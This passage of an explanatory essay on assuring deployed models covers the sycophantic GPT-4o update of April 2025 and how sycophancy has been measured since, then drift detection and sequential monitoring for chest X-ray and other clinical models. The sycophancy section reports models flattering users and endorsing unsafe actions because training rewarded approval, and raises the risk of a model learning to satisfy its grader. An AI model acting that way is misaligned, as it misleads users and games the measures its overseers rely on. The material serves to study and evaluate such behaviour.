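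A simple model shows how several harmless-looking changes can add up to a harmful one. Let w be the weight of user approval in training and 1 − w the weight of the primary signal. Suppose that one extra unit of flattery raises approval by g points and lowers the primary signal by c points. The total reward for that unit is

wg − (1 − w)c,

which is positive once w exceeds c / (c + g). With g = 3 and c = 2, the tipping point is w = 0.4. Suppose w starts at 0.2, one change would raise it to 0.35 and another would raise it to 0.3. Either change alone leaves flattery unprofitable. Both together bring w to 0.45, and training now pushes the model towards flattery. The numbers are invented and real reward signals are messier, but the pattern fits OpenAI's description of changes that looked fine individually and tipped the balance in combination. It is also a reason to test the combined model for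 sycophancy even if every ingredient has passed.

The A/B test could not catch the problem, because it measured approval too. When flattery raises approval, a sycophantic model scores higher than a frank one of equal quality. Recruiting more users would have made the estimate more precise without changing what it estimated. The later complaints are consistent with the test result, which was an average over everyone who tried the model. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and a minority can be appalled by a model that most people rate highly.

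### A missing test or an overruled warning

OpenAI admits that none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its research on related matters, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Perez and colleagues had already found that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts.

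But the missing test only partly explains the release. OpenAI had evaluations for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch, and it would probably have used a sycophancy score the same way. Testers had also raised subjective concerns, and OpenAI describes asking itself whether to hold back the update because of those alone. It had no rule for how much weight to give them against a good A/B result. The weak release rule matters more than the missing test, since a rule that let testers stop a launch would have been enough even without a new test.

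*Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, written by a former leader of OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argues that the company should have had sycophancy tests but also asks what they would have shown. A bad test score might still have been harder to overrule than a feeling that something was wrong.

Giving testers a veto could also block good updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year and has not reported how often testers felt uneasy about a version that turned out well. If they usually do, their warnings have a low positive predictive value, like the sepsis alerts, and a firm that obeyed every warning would hold back many good updates. A sensible rule would have a tester's objection trigger a targeted test before release, which would delay the update by days rather than block it.

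### The new release rules

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It would act on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B results looked good, the reverse of what it had done in April. It also announced sycophancy tests before release, more weight for spot checks, and in some cases an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model first. It said it would tell users about even subtle updates and list known limitations. OpenAI's earlier account had also included a plan to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in feedback.

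These rules address the right failure, but they are loose acceptance criteria. OpenAI did not specify a maximum sycophancy score, how many testers must object, or who decides when the evidence conflicts. The commercial pressure also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" because the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. The linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

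### Measuring sycophancy since then

The first published sycophancy figures came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores, where lower is better, on a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could elicit a bad response. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also checked a random sample of the main model's real answers and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The main model's score on the fixed messages was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, so the two methods roughly agree.

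This is much better evidence than OpenAI had in April, but the company gave the live result only as a percentage reduction, so the actual rate is unknown. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If OpenAI used the same kind of grader for training and testing, the model may have learned to satisfy the grader, much as its predecessor had learned to satisfy users.

Later OpenAI publications cover problems related to sycophancy more than sycophancy itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* records that the company added a test set for emotional reliance in October 2025. The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers disallowed content, images and simulated mental health conversations, but has no section on sycophancy. Four weeks after that model's release, an OpenAI research lead announced a new version that was less sycophantic, but the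 announcement, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, gives no figure. The model safety and health chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also report on emotional reliance and mental health but include no sycophancy score.

OpenAI now has a method that would suit the problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader counts the bad replies, then repeats the count on live traffic after release. The grader applies a written definition of a bad reply, so users' approval doesn't affect the count.

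The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour this way, but not sycophancy. One of the closest was emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage harmful dependency. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 10.6 such replies per 100,000, slightly below the previous model's 12.6. They discovered that the problem had grown only after release, when they measured 32.1 per 100,000. Forecasts and live rates agreed far better overall, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases.

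The most informative figures from live use come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), for which the company ran an automatic grader over about 38,000 conversations in which people had asked its chatbot, Claude, what to do in their own lives. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total and so about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was also sycophantic more often when the user pushed back (18%) than when the user did not (9%).

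Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship scenarios and tested them on real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. The test used deliberately hard cases, so the 25% rate may not have halved in ordinary use. Anthropic cautions that another Claude model graded the conversations and may have misjudged some of them. Anthropic also says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data in particular.

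Researchers outside the companies have several benchmarks for different kinds of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three of them. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it, a test based on Perez and colleagues' work measures how often it echoes the user's opinions on topics such as politics, and ELEPHANT measures how often it excessively protects the user's self-image. A model could stick to correct arithmetic answers when challenged and still praise every business plan, so a good SycEval score would have given little assurance about the April 2025 update.

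In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways of defining sycophancy for measurement and object that current research does not check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. It is also useful to compare a system's answers with what another person would have said. *From Preference Data to Personalization* summarises work on interpersonal advice by Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than humans do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical.

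Outsiders can't sample a company's live traffic, but they can use public conversations as a partial substitute. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and got forecasts that were weaker but still informative. An independent laboratory could use WildChat to estimate sycophancy in any model it can query, with a grader that the model's developer did not train against.

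## Chest X-rays in the pandemic: detecting a change in the inputs

The pandemic that led Michigan to switch off its sepsis alarm also changed what radiologists saw. From March 2020, X-rays with cloudy patches in both lungs went from uncommon to frequent, while many patients with other complaints stayed at home. Within weeks, any model that read chest X-rays was receiving different inputs. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could detect such a change without anyone checking the model's answers. This would be useful because a hospital has the images at once, while correct diagnoses may come late or cost money.

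### A steady score while the patients changed

The researchers used 239,235 frontal chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They started from a public neural network, TorchXRayVision, and trained it further on 10,000 Trillium scans from early 2016. For each X-ray, the network gives a probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The researchers took the correct answers from radiologists' written reports, using a program that extracts the findings.

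To simulate monitoring a deployed model, the researchers moved through the years in 30-day steps. At each step they drew 500 recent images and 500 older ones, with a 30-day gap between the two periods, and tested whether the two sets differed. They also tracked the model's AUROC, averaged over the findings.

The average AUROC hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19, but a drift detector flagged, after a delay, both the arrival of the disease and the end of the wave. It could flag the end because its baseline also moved forward in time, and by then the baseline was full of pandemic patients. With a moving baseline, however, the test may never raise an alarm if the patients change slowly over several years, because each month looks much like the one before.

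The AUROC may have stayed steady for several reasons. The score for any one finding doesn't depend on how common that finding is, and an average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them. The list of findings also predates the pandemic, so the score reflects whether the model could still find signs such as consolidation, not whether it was useful for patients with a new disease. The program that read the reports may also have made more mistakes, a risk Kore and colleagues raise for automatic labels in general. The steady score is fair evidence that the model's average ranking ability held up, but weaker evidence that its answers were safe to rely on.

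### How to compare two sets of images

All the detectors in the study rely on a two-sample test. The analyst takes a sample of old inputs and a sample of new ones, measures how far apart they are, and calculates the p-value, which is how often chance would produce a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. Researchers usually count a p-value below 0.05 as a detection, so a hospital that repeats the test every month will get some false alarms.

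For a single number, such as a patient's age, the standard choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(z) be the share of a sample with a value of z or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' curves:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)| over all values z.

Suppose 38% of last year's patients were under 65, but only 27% of this month's were. The curves are 0.11 apart at that age, so D is at least 0.11. With n patients in each sample, chance produces a D above about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. That limit is 0.19 for 100 patients per sample and 0.086 for 500, so the change would be detectable with 500 but might not be with 100.

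This model accepts X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels, or about 50,000 numbers. An analyst could run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number, requiring a much smaller p-value to allow for the number of tests, but separate tests can't detect a change in the relationships between the numbers. For example, suppose half of all images are bright and half are sharp. If the sharp images used to be the bright ones but are now the dark ones, separate tests of brightness and sharpness would find no change, because half the images are still bright and half are still sharp.

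Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole images instead. It needs a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two items. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), whose *Failing Loudly* supplied the method that Kore and colleagues followed, used

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 as they get further apart. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity fades, and they took the median distance between items in the data. With X and X′ drawn from the old inputs and Y and Y′ from the new ones, *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the formula as

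MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)].

MMD² is the average similarity within the old set plus the average similarity within the new set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. If all three averages are 0.60, MMD² is zero. If the average between the sets is only 0.55, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. To get a p-value, the analyst pools all the images, splits them at random into two sets, recalculates MMD² and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a value at least as large as the original.

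MMD works badly on raw pixels because tests of this kind lose statistical power as the number of dimensions grows. Kore and colleagues therefore compressed each image to 512 numbers with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. One network reduces an image to a short list of numbers and the other tries to rebuild the image from that list, so the list has to keep the main features. Their autoencoder had been trained on several public collections of chest X-rays.

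Another way to compress an image is to use the classifier itself. In black-box shift detection, the analyst compares the model's outputs on old and new images, which here means 14 probabilities per image, and needs no correct answers. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) worked out when this is sound in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They assumed that diseases become more or less common but look the same as before. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If a share π of patients have pneumonia, the share it flags is

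0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.7π.

The model flags 17% of patients when π is 10% and 24% when π is 20%. A hospital that sees 24% can calculate the new π as (0.24 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 20%. This works even if the model is inaccurate, as long as it flags the sick and the healthy at different rates. With many classes, the confusion matrix, the table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class, must be invertible.

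COVID-19 broke the assumption because lungs began to show patterns that had been uncommon. But Rabanser and colleagues found in *Failing Loudly* that testing the classifier's outputs was the best method overall, even for changes that violated the assumption. They also found that many separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests did about as well as MMD. Kore and colleagues used MMD on the autoencoder's numbers, the classifier's outputs, and both combined. The combination was usually the most sensitive, but the classifier's outputs alone were nearly as good.

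### How large a change, and how many images

The pandemic was a single, very large change, so Kore and colleagues also created artificial drifts to learn what smaller changes would do. They took two sets of 4,000 images and replaced between 5% and 50% of the second set with images of one kind of patient. The AUROC stayed fairly steady through most of these changes, as it had with COVID-19.

Replacing 5% of the images with those of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger a detection, but for patients aged 65 and over it took 30%. These changes raised the share of young adults from 6% to about 11% and the share of older people from 62% to about 73%. Growth in a rarer group was not always easier to detect, since an increase in inpatients, who made up 57% of the original patients, was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients, who made up 19%. The researchers could not explain the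 differences. A hospital therefore can't assume that a detector that works for one group will work for another.

The number of images mattered as much. When the researchers added men, the joint detector needed 4,000 images in each set and a 40% replacement to reach a p-value below 0.05. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. The detector had detected the arrival of COVID-19 with only 500 images, which suggests that the pandemic altered the images much more than a large change in the patients' sex did. A big radiology department takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months, so its warning may come too late.

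Simpler tests would be better at detecting changes like these. The rise in older patients to 73% is the same change as in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov example above, where 500 recorded ages were enough to detect it. If half of the original patients were men, the 40% replacement raised their share to 70%, and the records of 100 patients would be enough to show this. Image detectors are most useful for changes that nobody has recorded, such as an unfamiliar disease or a badly adjusted scanner.

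*Failing Loudly* shows the same dependence on size more systematically. Rabanser and colleagues altered two standard datasets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects, by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The table gives the share of trials in which their best detector, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the classifier's outputs, found the change.

| Size of change | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
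|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% |

Removing examples of one class counted as a small change. The detector found it in 7% of trials with 100 images and in 40% with 1,000. This is a weakness for assurance because a change in the mix of cases can do a lot of harm.

### The population stability index

Many organisations don't calculate p-values at all, but use the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. A bank uses it to check that this year's applicants resemble those on whom it built its scoring model. The analyst sorts the inputs into bins, such as income bands. If q is a bin's share of the old inputs and p its share of the new ones, then

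PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q),

where the sum runs over all bins. By the customary reading, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) sets out, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one.

Suppose that pneumonia cases grow from 10% to 20% of a hospital's X-rays. The pneumonia bin contributes (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.069, and the bin for all other cases contributes (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80/0.90) = 0.012. The PSI is 0.08, which counts as no substantial change, although the share of pneumonia cases has doubled. The index is even less sensitive to changes in smaller groups.

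| Share of inputs in one group | PSI |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.007 |
| 5% to 10.7% | 0.05 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.08 |
| 5% to 30% | 0.52 |

The second and fourth rows come from the opening example, in which the model fails its buyer's criterion once rare cases exceed 10.7% of the total. At that share, the PSI is only 0.05, half the customary lowest alert level of 0.1. A limit on the share of rare cases, based on what the buyer needs, is a much better alarm than that PSI threshold.

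The customary thresholds also ignore sample size. Yurdakul (2018) objects in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss changes. When nothing has changed, the PSI still averages roughly (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m) for k bins and samples of n and m cases. With ten bins and 100 cases in each sample, the average is 0.18, so a small clinic would usually mistake noise for a change. With 10,000 cases in each, the average is about 0.002, and a large bank could have overwhelming evidence of a real change while its PSI remained far below 0.1.

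A category absent from the old data makes the PSI infinite, because the formula divides by q. An analyst can avoid this by merging bins, but a scanner model or diagnosis that has never appeared before should trigger its own alert.

### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Even a perfect drift detector would not show that a model had got worse. Rabanser and colleagues took photographs of objects from all angles and used those from one half-turn as the old data and those from the other as the new. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier recognised the objects equally well in both. The tests also found a difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had long treated as interchangeable. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this did not make the classifier less accurate either.

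*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more exact demonstration with chest X-rays, using two public classifiers from the TorchXRayVision family. Each classifier turns an image into 1,024 internal numbers, h, and its last layer calculates the outputs as Wh + b, where W is a fixed matrix and b a fixed list of numbers. Adding to h any change δ for which Wδ = 0 leaves the outputs the same. Because there are far fewer outputs than internal numbers, 1,013 of the 1,024 dimensions allow such changes. The researchers made six of these changes. A drift test on a compressed version of the internal numbers correctly detected all six, though none affected the model's answers, and a test on the outputs never raised an alarm.

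They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and contrast changes. The test on internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%. To measure harm, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). The average shift in the model's probabilities predicted how much this score would worsen with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a guess based on average harm. The internal numbers predicted it no better than the guess. But they were the best predictor when harm was measured as a drop in AUROC, so a hospital has to decide which kind of failure it cares about before it chooses a monitor.

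These distortions were computer-generated, and both classifiers scored below the AUROC of 0.75 that the researchers had required in advance. The researchers repeated the work with two different networks that scored 0.77, and again drift did not correspond to harm. In this second round, they also deliberately shifted the outputs. The larger shifts worsened the Brier score and triggered the test on outputs every time, but the test on internal numbers detected none of them.

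Concept drift can escape every detector described so far. If radiologists adopt a stricter definition of an enlarged heart, the X-rays and the model's outputs stay the same, but some of those outputs are now wrong. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists diagnostic criteria and reporting standards among the changes that can degrade a model. Hospitals can find this kind of error only by comparing the model's outputs with new correct answers.

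Checking the answers can also fail if the sample no longer resembles the patients. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital with 90% male patients that audits 90 men and 10 women every month. Seven of the men and two of the women have false alerts, a rate of 9%. If the hospital's patients become 90% female and the audit sample stays the same, the audit will still show 9%, though the true rate has risen to about 19%. With a drift detector, the auditors would know to draw a new sample. This is the best argument for monitoring inputs even where a hospital already measures performance, and it holds even if drift isn't harmful in itself.

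*Failing Loudly* proposes a way to check whether a detected drift is harmful. The analyst trains a second model to tell new inputs from old ones, then asks an expert to label the inputs that this model most confidently classifies as new. If the original model does badly on those inputs, the drift is probably harmful. In the experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. Because the check looks at the most unusual inputs, it may make the overall damage appear worse than it is.

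### Results from hospitals in 2025 and 2026

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several researchers with the Trillium work, found drift that did cause harm. The team used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals, two of them Trillium's. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, and they applied MMD to its outputs. They detected drift when two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, became less frequent at one hospital. The model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and, after the change in BNP testing, by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system.

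The detector found no drift when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test. It also found none when the researchers treated the pandemic as one long period, but with a 14-day window it found a change in April 2020. A long window can average out a brief change, but a short one contains fewer patients.

Subasri and colleagues also simulated retraining the model whenever they detected drift, and reported that this raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model alone. That figure is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing, yet the paper reports scores of 0.75 to 0.87 for it in individual groups of patients. The study is better evidence that drift detection can find harmful changes than that automatic retraining produces any particular gain.

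Retraining may also be the wrong response. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a method that distinguishes a change in disease prevalence from a change in how the images look, and tests it on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. If a disease has become more common, adjusting the model's probabilities may be enough. If a new scanner has changed the images, that adjustment can make the probabilities less accurate, according to work summarised in *Agentic systems in computational pathology*.

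Published accounts of monitoring in live use are still rare, and they describe more modest successes. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 input features to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should follow up first. In mid-2023 its monitoring detected drift in one feature, a patient's latest result on a blood test called LDH. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) presents this as a success. It does not report any harm from the drift, but notes that the predictions could have been affected if the feature had been more important to the model.

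The Mayo Clinic has the most detailed record. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of the AI* how its radiology department monitors 17 of its own algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team uses Kolmogorov–Smirnov and other tests on patient characteristics and scanner settings, but it made some of its most useful discoveries by counting how often each algorithm ran. Two algorithms' weekly runs dropped to zero, one because technologists had renamed a type of scan and the software no longer sent it the images, and the other because a change in the computer systems had cut the connection. Tests of accuracy or drift could not have found either fault, because the algorithms were receiving no images.

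A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept crashing. Specialists needed a median of 19 minutes to finish a case when it worked and 44 when it failed. Individual complaints showed no pattern, but an annual review traced most of the failures to the larger images and thinner slices from a new kind of CT scanner. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began developing a new model. The team's monitoring now raises an alert whenever a scanner model appears for the first time or a setting falls outside the range seen before. These alerts require no statistical test or minimum number of patients.

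## When to raise an alarm: repeated checks and missing labels

The Mayo Clinic's alerts for new scanners need no statistics, but a hospital needs repeated statistical tests to find out whether a model has become less accurate. Suppose the hospital runs a test on new cases every week and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05. In a week when nothing is wrong, there is a 95% chance of no alarm. The chance of no alarm in 52 such weeks is 0.95^52, or 7%. The hospital therefore has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes, and on average it will have two or three.

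A stricter limit of 0.05/52, or about 0.001, would bring the chance of a false alarm during the year back to 5%. But a real decline would then have to be larger or last longer before the test detected it, and the hospital would have to decide in advance how many tests to run.

The same problem arises when each test reuses all the data collected so far. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) demonstrated this with simulated yes-or-no results by repeatedly recalculating a standard lower bound on the average, which should be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound met that standard at any single moment, but the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%. Correcting for the repeated tests made the bound looser than one from a method based on betting.

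### A score that cannot be expected to grow

The betting method keeps one running score and raises an alarm only if the score gets high enough. Suppose a hospital accepted a model with an error rate of 5% and wants to know if the rate has risen to 10%. Staff check a random sample of the model's answers, one by one. The score starts at 1. An error is twice as likely at a 10% error rate as at 5%, so each error multiplies the score by 0.10/0.05 = 2. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. If the error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is

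0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1,

so there is no reason to expect the score to grow.

Statisticians call this kind of score a test martingale and often compare it to a gambler's money. The gambler starts with £1 and bets that the model has got worse. As long as the error rate is 5%, the bets are fair. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how lucky the gambler can get:

P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

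For α = 5%, 1/α is 20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching £20. If the chance of reaching £20 were more than 5%, the gambler would end with more than 0.05 × £20 = £1 on average. This is impossible, because no plan for stopping can raise the average above £1 when the bets are fair. A hospital that raises an alarm when the score reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks the score and however many years it continues.

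If the error rate is 10%, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln 0.947 = 0.0207 per case. It takes about 145 labelled cases (those for which someone has supplied the correct answer, or label) to reach the required ln 20, or 3.0. These cases would include 14 or 15 errors, compared with about seven at the old rate.

The multipliers are chosen to detect one particular change, so the method can miss others. At a true error rate of 7%, this score tends to shrink and may never reach 20, even though errors have become 40% more common. A hospital that wants to detect such a rise needs smaller multipliers, or several scores designed for different error rates.

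Another weakness is that the gambler loses money while the model works well. After 1,000 cases at a 5% error rate, the score has typically fallen below one ten-millionth. If the rate then rises to 10%, the alarm takes about 950 cases instead of 145. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this by starting a new £1 bet at every case and adding up the money from all the bets. If M is the total, each case changes it to

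M_new = (1 + M_old) × multiplier.

The total now grows even when nothing is wrong, because the gambler keeps adding money, so Ville's limit no longer applies. The procedure instead guarantees that if the alarm goes off when the total reaches c, the average number of cases before the first false alarm, called the average run length, is at least c. With c = 20,000, the bet that starts when the error rate doubles would trigger the alarm by itself after about 480 cases, and the other bets can only make it go off sooner. But a hospital that monitors for long enough should expect a false alarm eventually.

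### Raising an alarm only for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted an alarm that ignores harmless drift. Their method estimates the model's error rate before and after deployment and allows for uncertainty in both. Let U be an upper bound on the error rate in the original test, L a lower bound on the error rate in use, and ε the increase that the user is willing to tolerate. The method raises an alarm when

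L > U + ε.

L comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, so users can check L after every case. They can also replace the error rate with any other measure of loss that has a maximum.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones in batches of 50. They tolerated a 10-point rise in the error rate and repeated each test 50 times. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently did harm, although this looks to a person like one of the mildest distortions. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs of objects, and only the thickest consistently did enough harm to trigger the alarm. A drift detector might have flagged all of these changes.

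When conditions keep changing, the method tracks the average error rate since deployment, so a low error rate early on can keep the average down after performance worsens. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate for its first 1,000 cases and 10% afterwards. Its average passes 7% only after another 667 cases, even with no allowance for uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each point in time, much as the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure starts new bets.

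*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses another kind of bet. For each new case, it measures how far the model's prediction was from the truth and calculates the share of earlier errors that are larger. This share is called a conformal p-value. If nothing has changed, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects larger errors can use the multiplier 1.5 − p, which is 1.48 for a p-value of 0.02 and 0.6 for a p-value of 0.9. The multiplier averages 1 if nothing has changed.

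WATCH also adapts to changes in the inputs. If a hospital begins to see more young patients, WATCH gives earlier young patients more weight in the ranking. Prinster and colleagues tested this on a US survey of medical spending, changing the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases without making the predictions worse. The unweighted version raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. A second score, which uses only the inputs, helps find the cause of an alarm. If the main score is high but the input score is low, the likely cause is concept drift.

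The researchers also measured how many cases passed between a harmful change and the alarm. The table gives averages over 200 runs under two guarantees: a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and an average run length of 20,000 cases.

| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, run length 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
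| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With the 1% limit, WATCH needed between a fifth and a third as many cases as the older method. With the other guarantee, its advantage was much smaller, and on the bicycle data it had none. Part of its advantage may come from using the size of each error, since the older method only recorded whether the truth fell outside a predicted range. The unweighted version was as fast as WATCH, so the weighting reduces needless alarms without speeding up necessary ones. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected their main theorem by adding a missing assumption, which holds in the setting they tested.

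These delays apply to sudden changes. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, unweighted conformal scores consistently detected only sharp changes and behaved much the same whether slow drift was harmful or harmless. One reason is that new cases join the pool used for ranking, so bad results gradually come to rank as normal, as they do with a moving baseline. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes the same effect. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proposes ranking new cases against a fixed set of old ones, using bets that account for the dependence this creates between successive ranks.

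It is hard to know in advance what to measure in free text. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that learns what to measure as it runs. It trains a classifier to tell recent texts from older ones and bets that the next text will also look recent. They tested it at the University of California, San Francisco, on an AI scribe, software that drafts a doctor's notes, using doctors' edits to drafts from the 60 days before and after a known update. Monitors that learned what to measure detected the change faster than those with a fixed measure, and needed only 30 earlier notes for comparison.

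That alarm reflected an improvement. Doctors were deleting less unnecessary material from the drafts, and rheumatologists confirmed that the drafts had become better organised. Edits are an easy-to-collect substitute for labels, but Zhou and colleagues note that they can also change because doctors have come to rely too much on the software.

### Labels that arrive late or rarely

A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower repays. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method still works with late labels, but the alarm is late too. Delays can also distort the error rate if some outcomes become known sooner than others. A default may show up in the third month, while a successful repayment is certain only at the end of the loan. If the lender uses labels as they arrive, defaults will be over-represented among the recent loans with known outcomes. The lender should compare loans of the same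 age.

When labels are scarce, a second model can supply provisional ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a few true labels to correct the second model's mistakes. Suppose the second model labels 8% of a large batch of answers as wrong. On a small random sample that people have also checked, it labels 7% as wrong, but the true figure is 10%. The corrected estimate is 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%. The correction removes the second model's bias on average, however poor that model is, but a better model gives a more precise estimate.

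The researchers tested this with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an experiment where images grew noisier, the average error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 when they used only the true labels. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In another test, they began giving a small language model harder questions at step 200. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the second model and step 530 without it.

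The second model therefore saved 30 or 40 steps, but the language model had still been failing for 300 steps before the alarm. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarm further.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some labels never arrive. A bank can't learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict from the inputs where the deployed model is likely to make large errors. They use old labelled cases to set a threshold for these predictions, then count how many new cases exceed it. The second model can be fairly inaccurate as long as it usually gives higher values to cases with larger errors.

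The researchers tested the method on US census data with models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained each model on one state's data for 2014, then switched to data from other states and years at case 3,300. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, at case 3,727 on average, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Some of the changes it missed may have been trivial, because any increase in error counted as harmful.

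The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the share of all cases that the second model wrongly flags does not rise after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this condition in realistic tests, but a user without labels cannot check whether it holds. Like the drift detectors, the method misses concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

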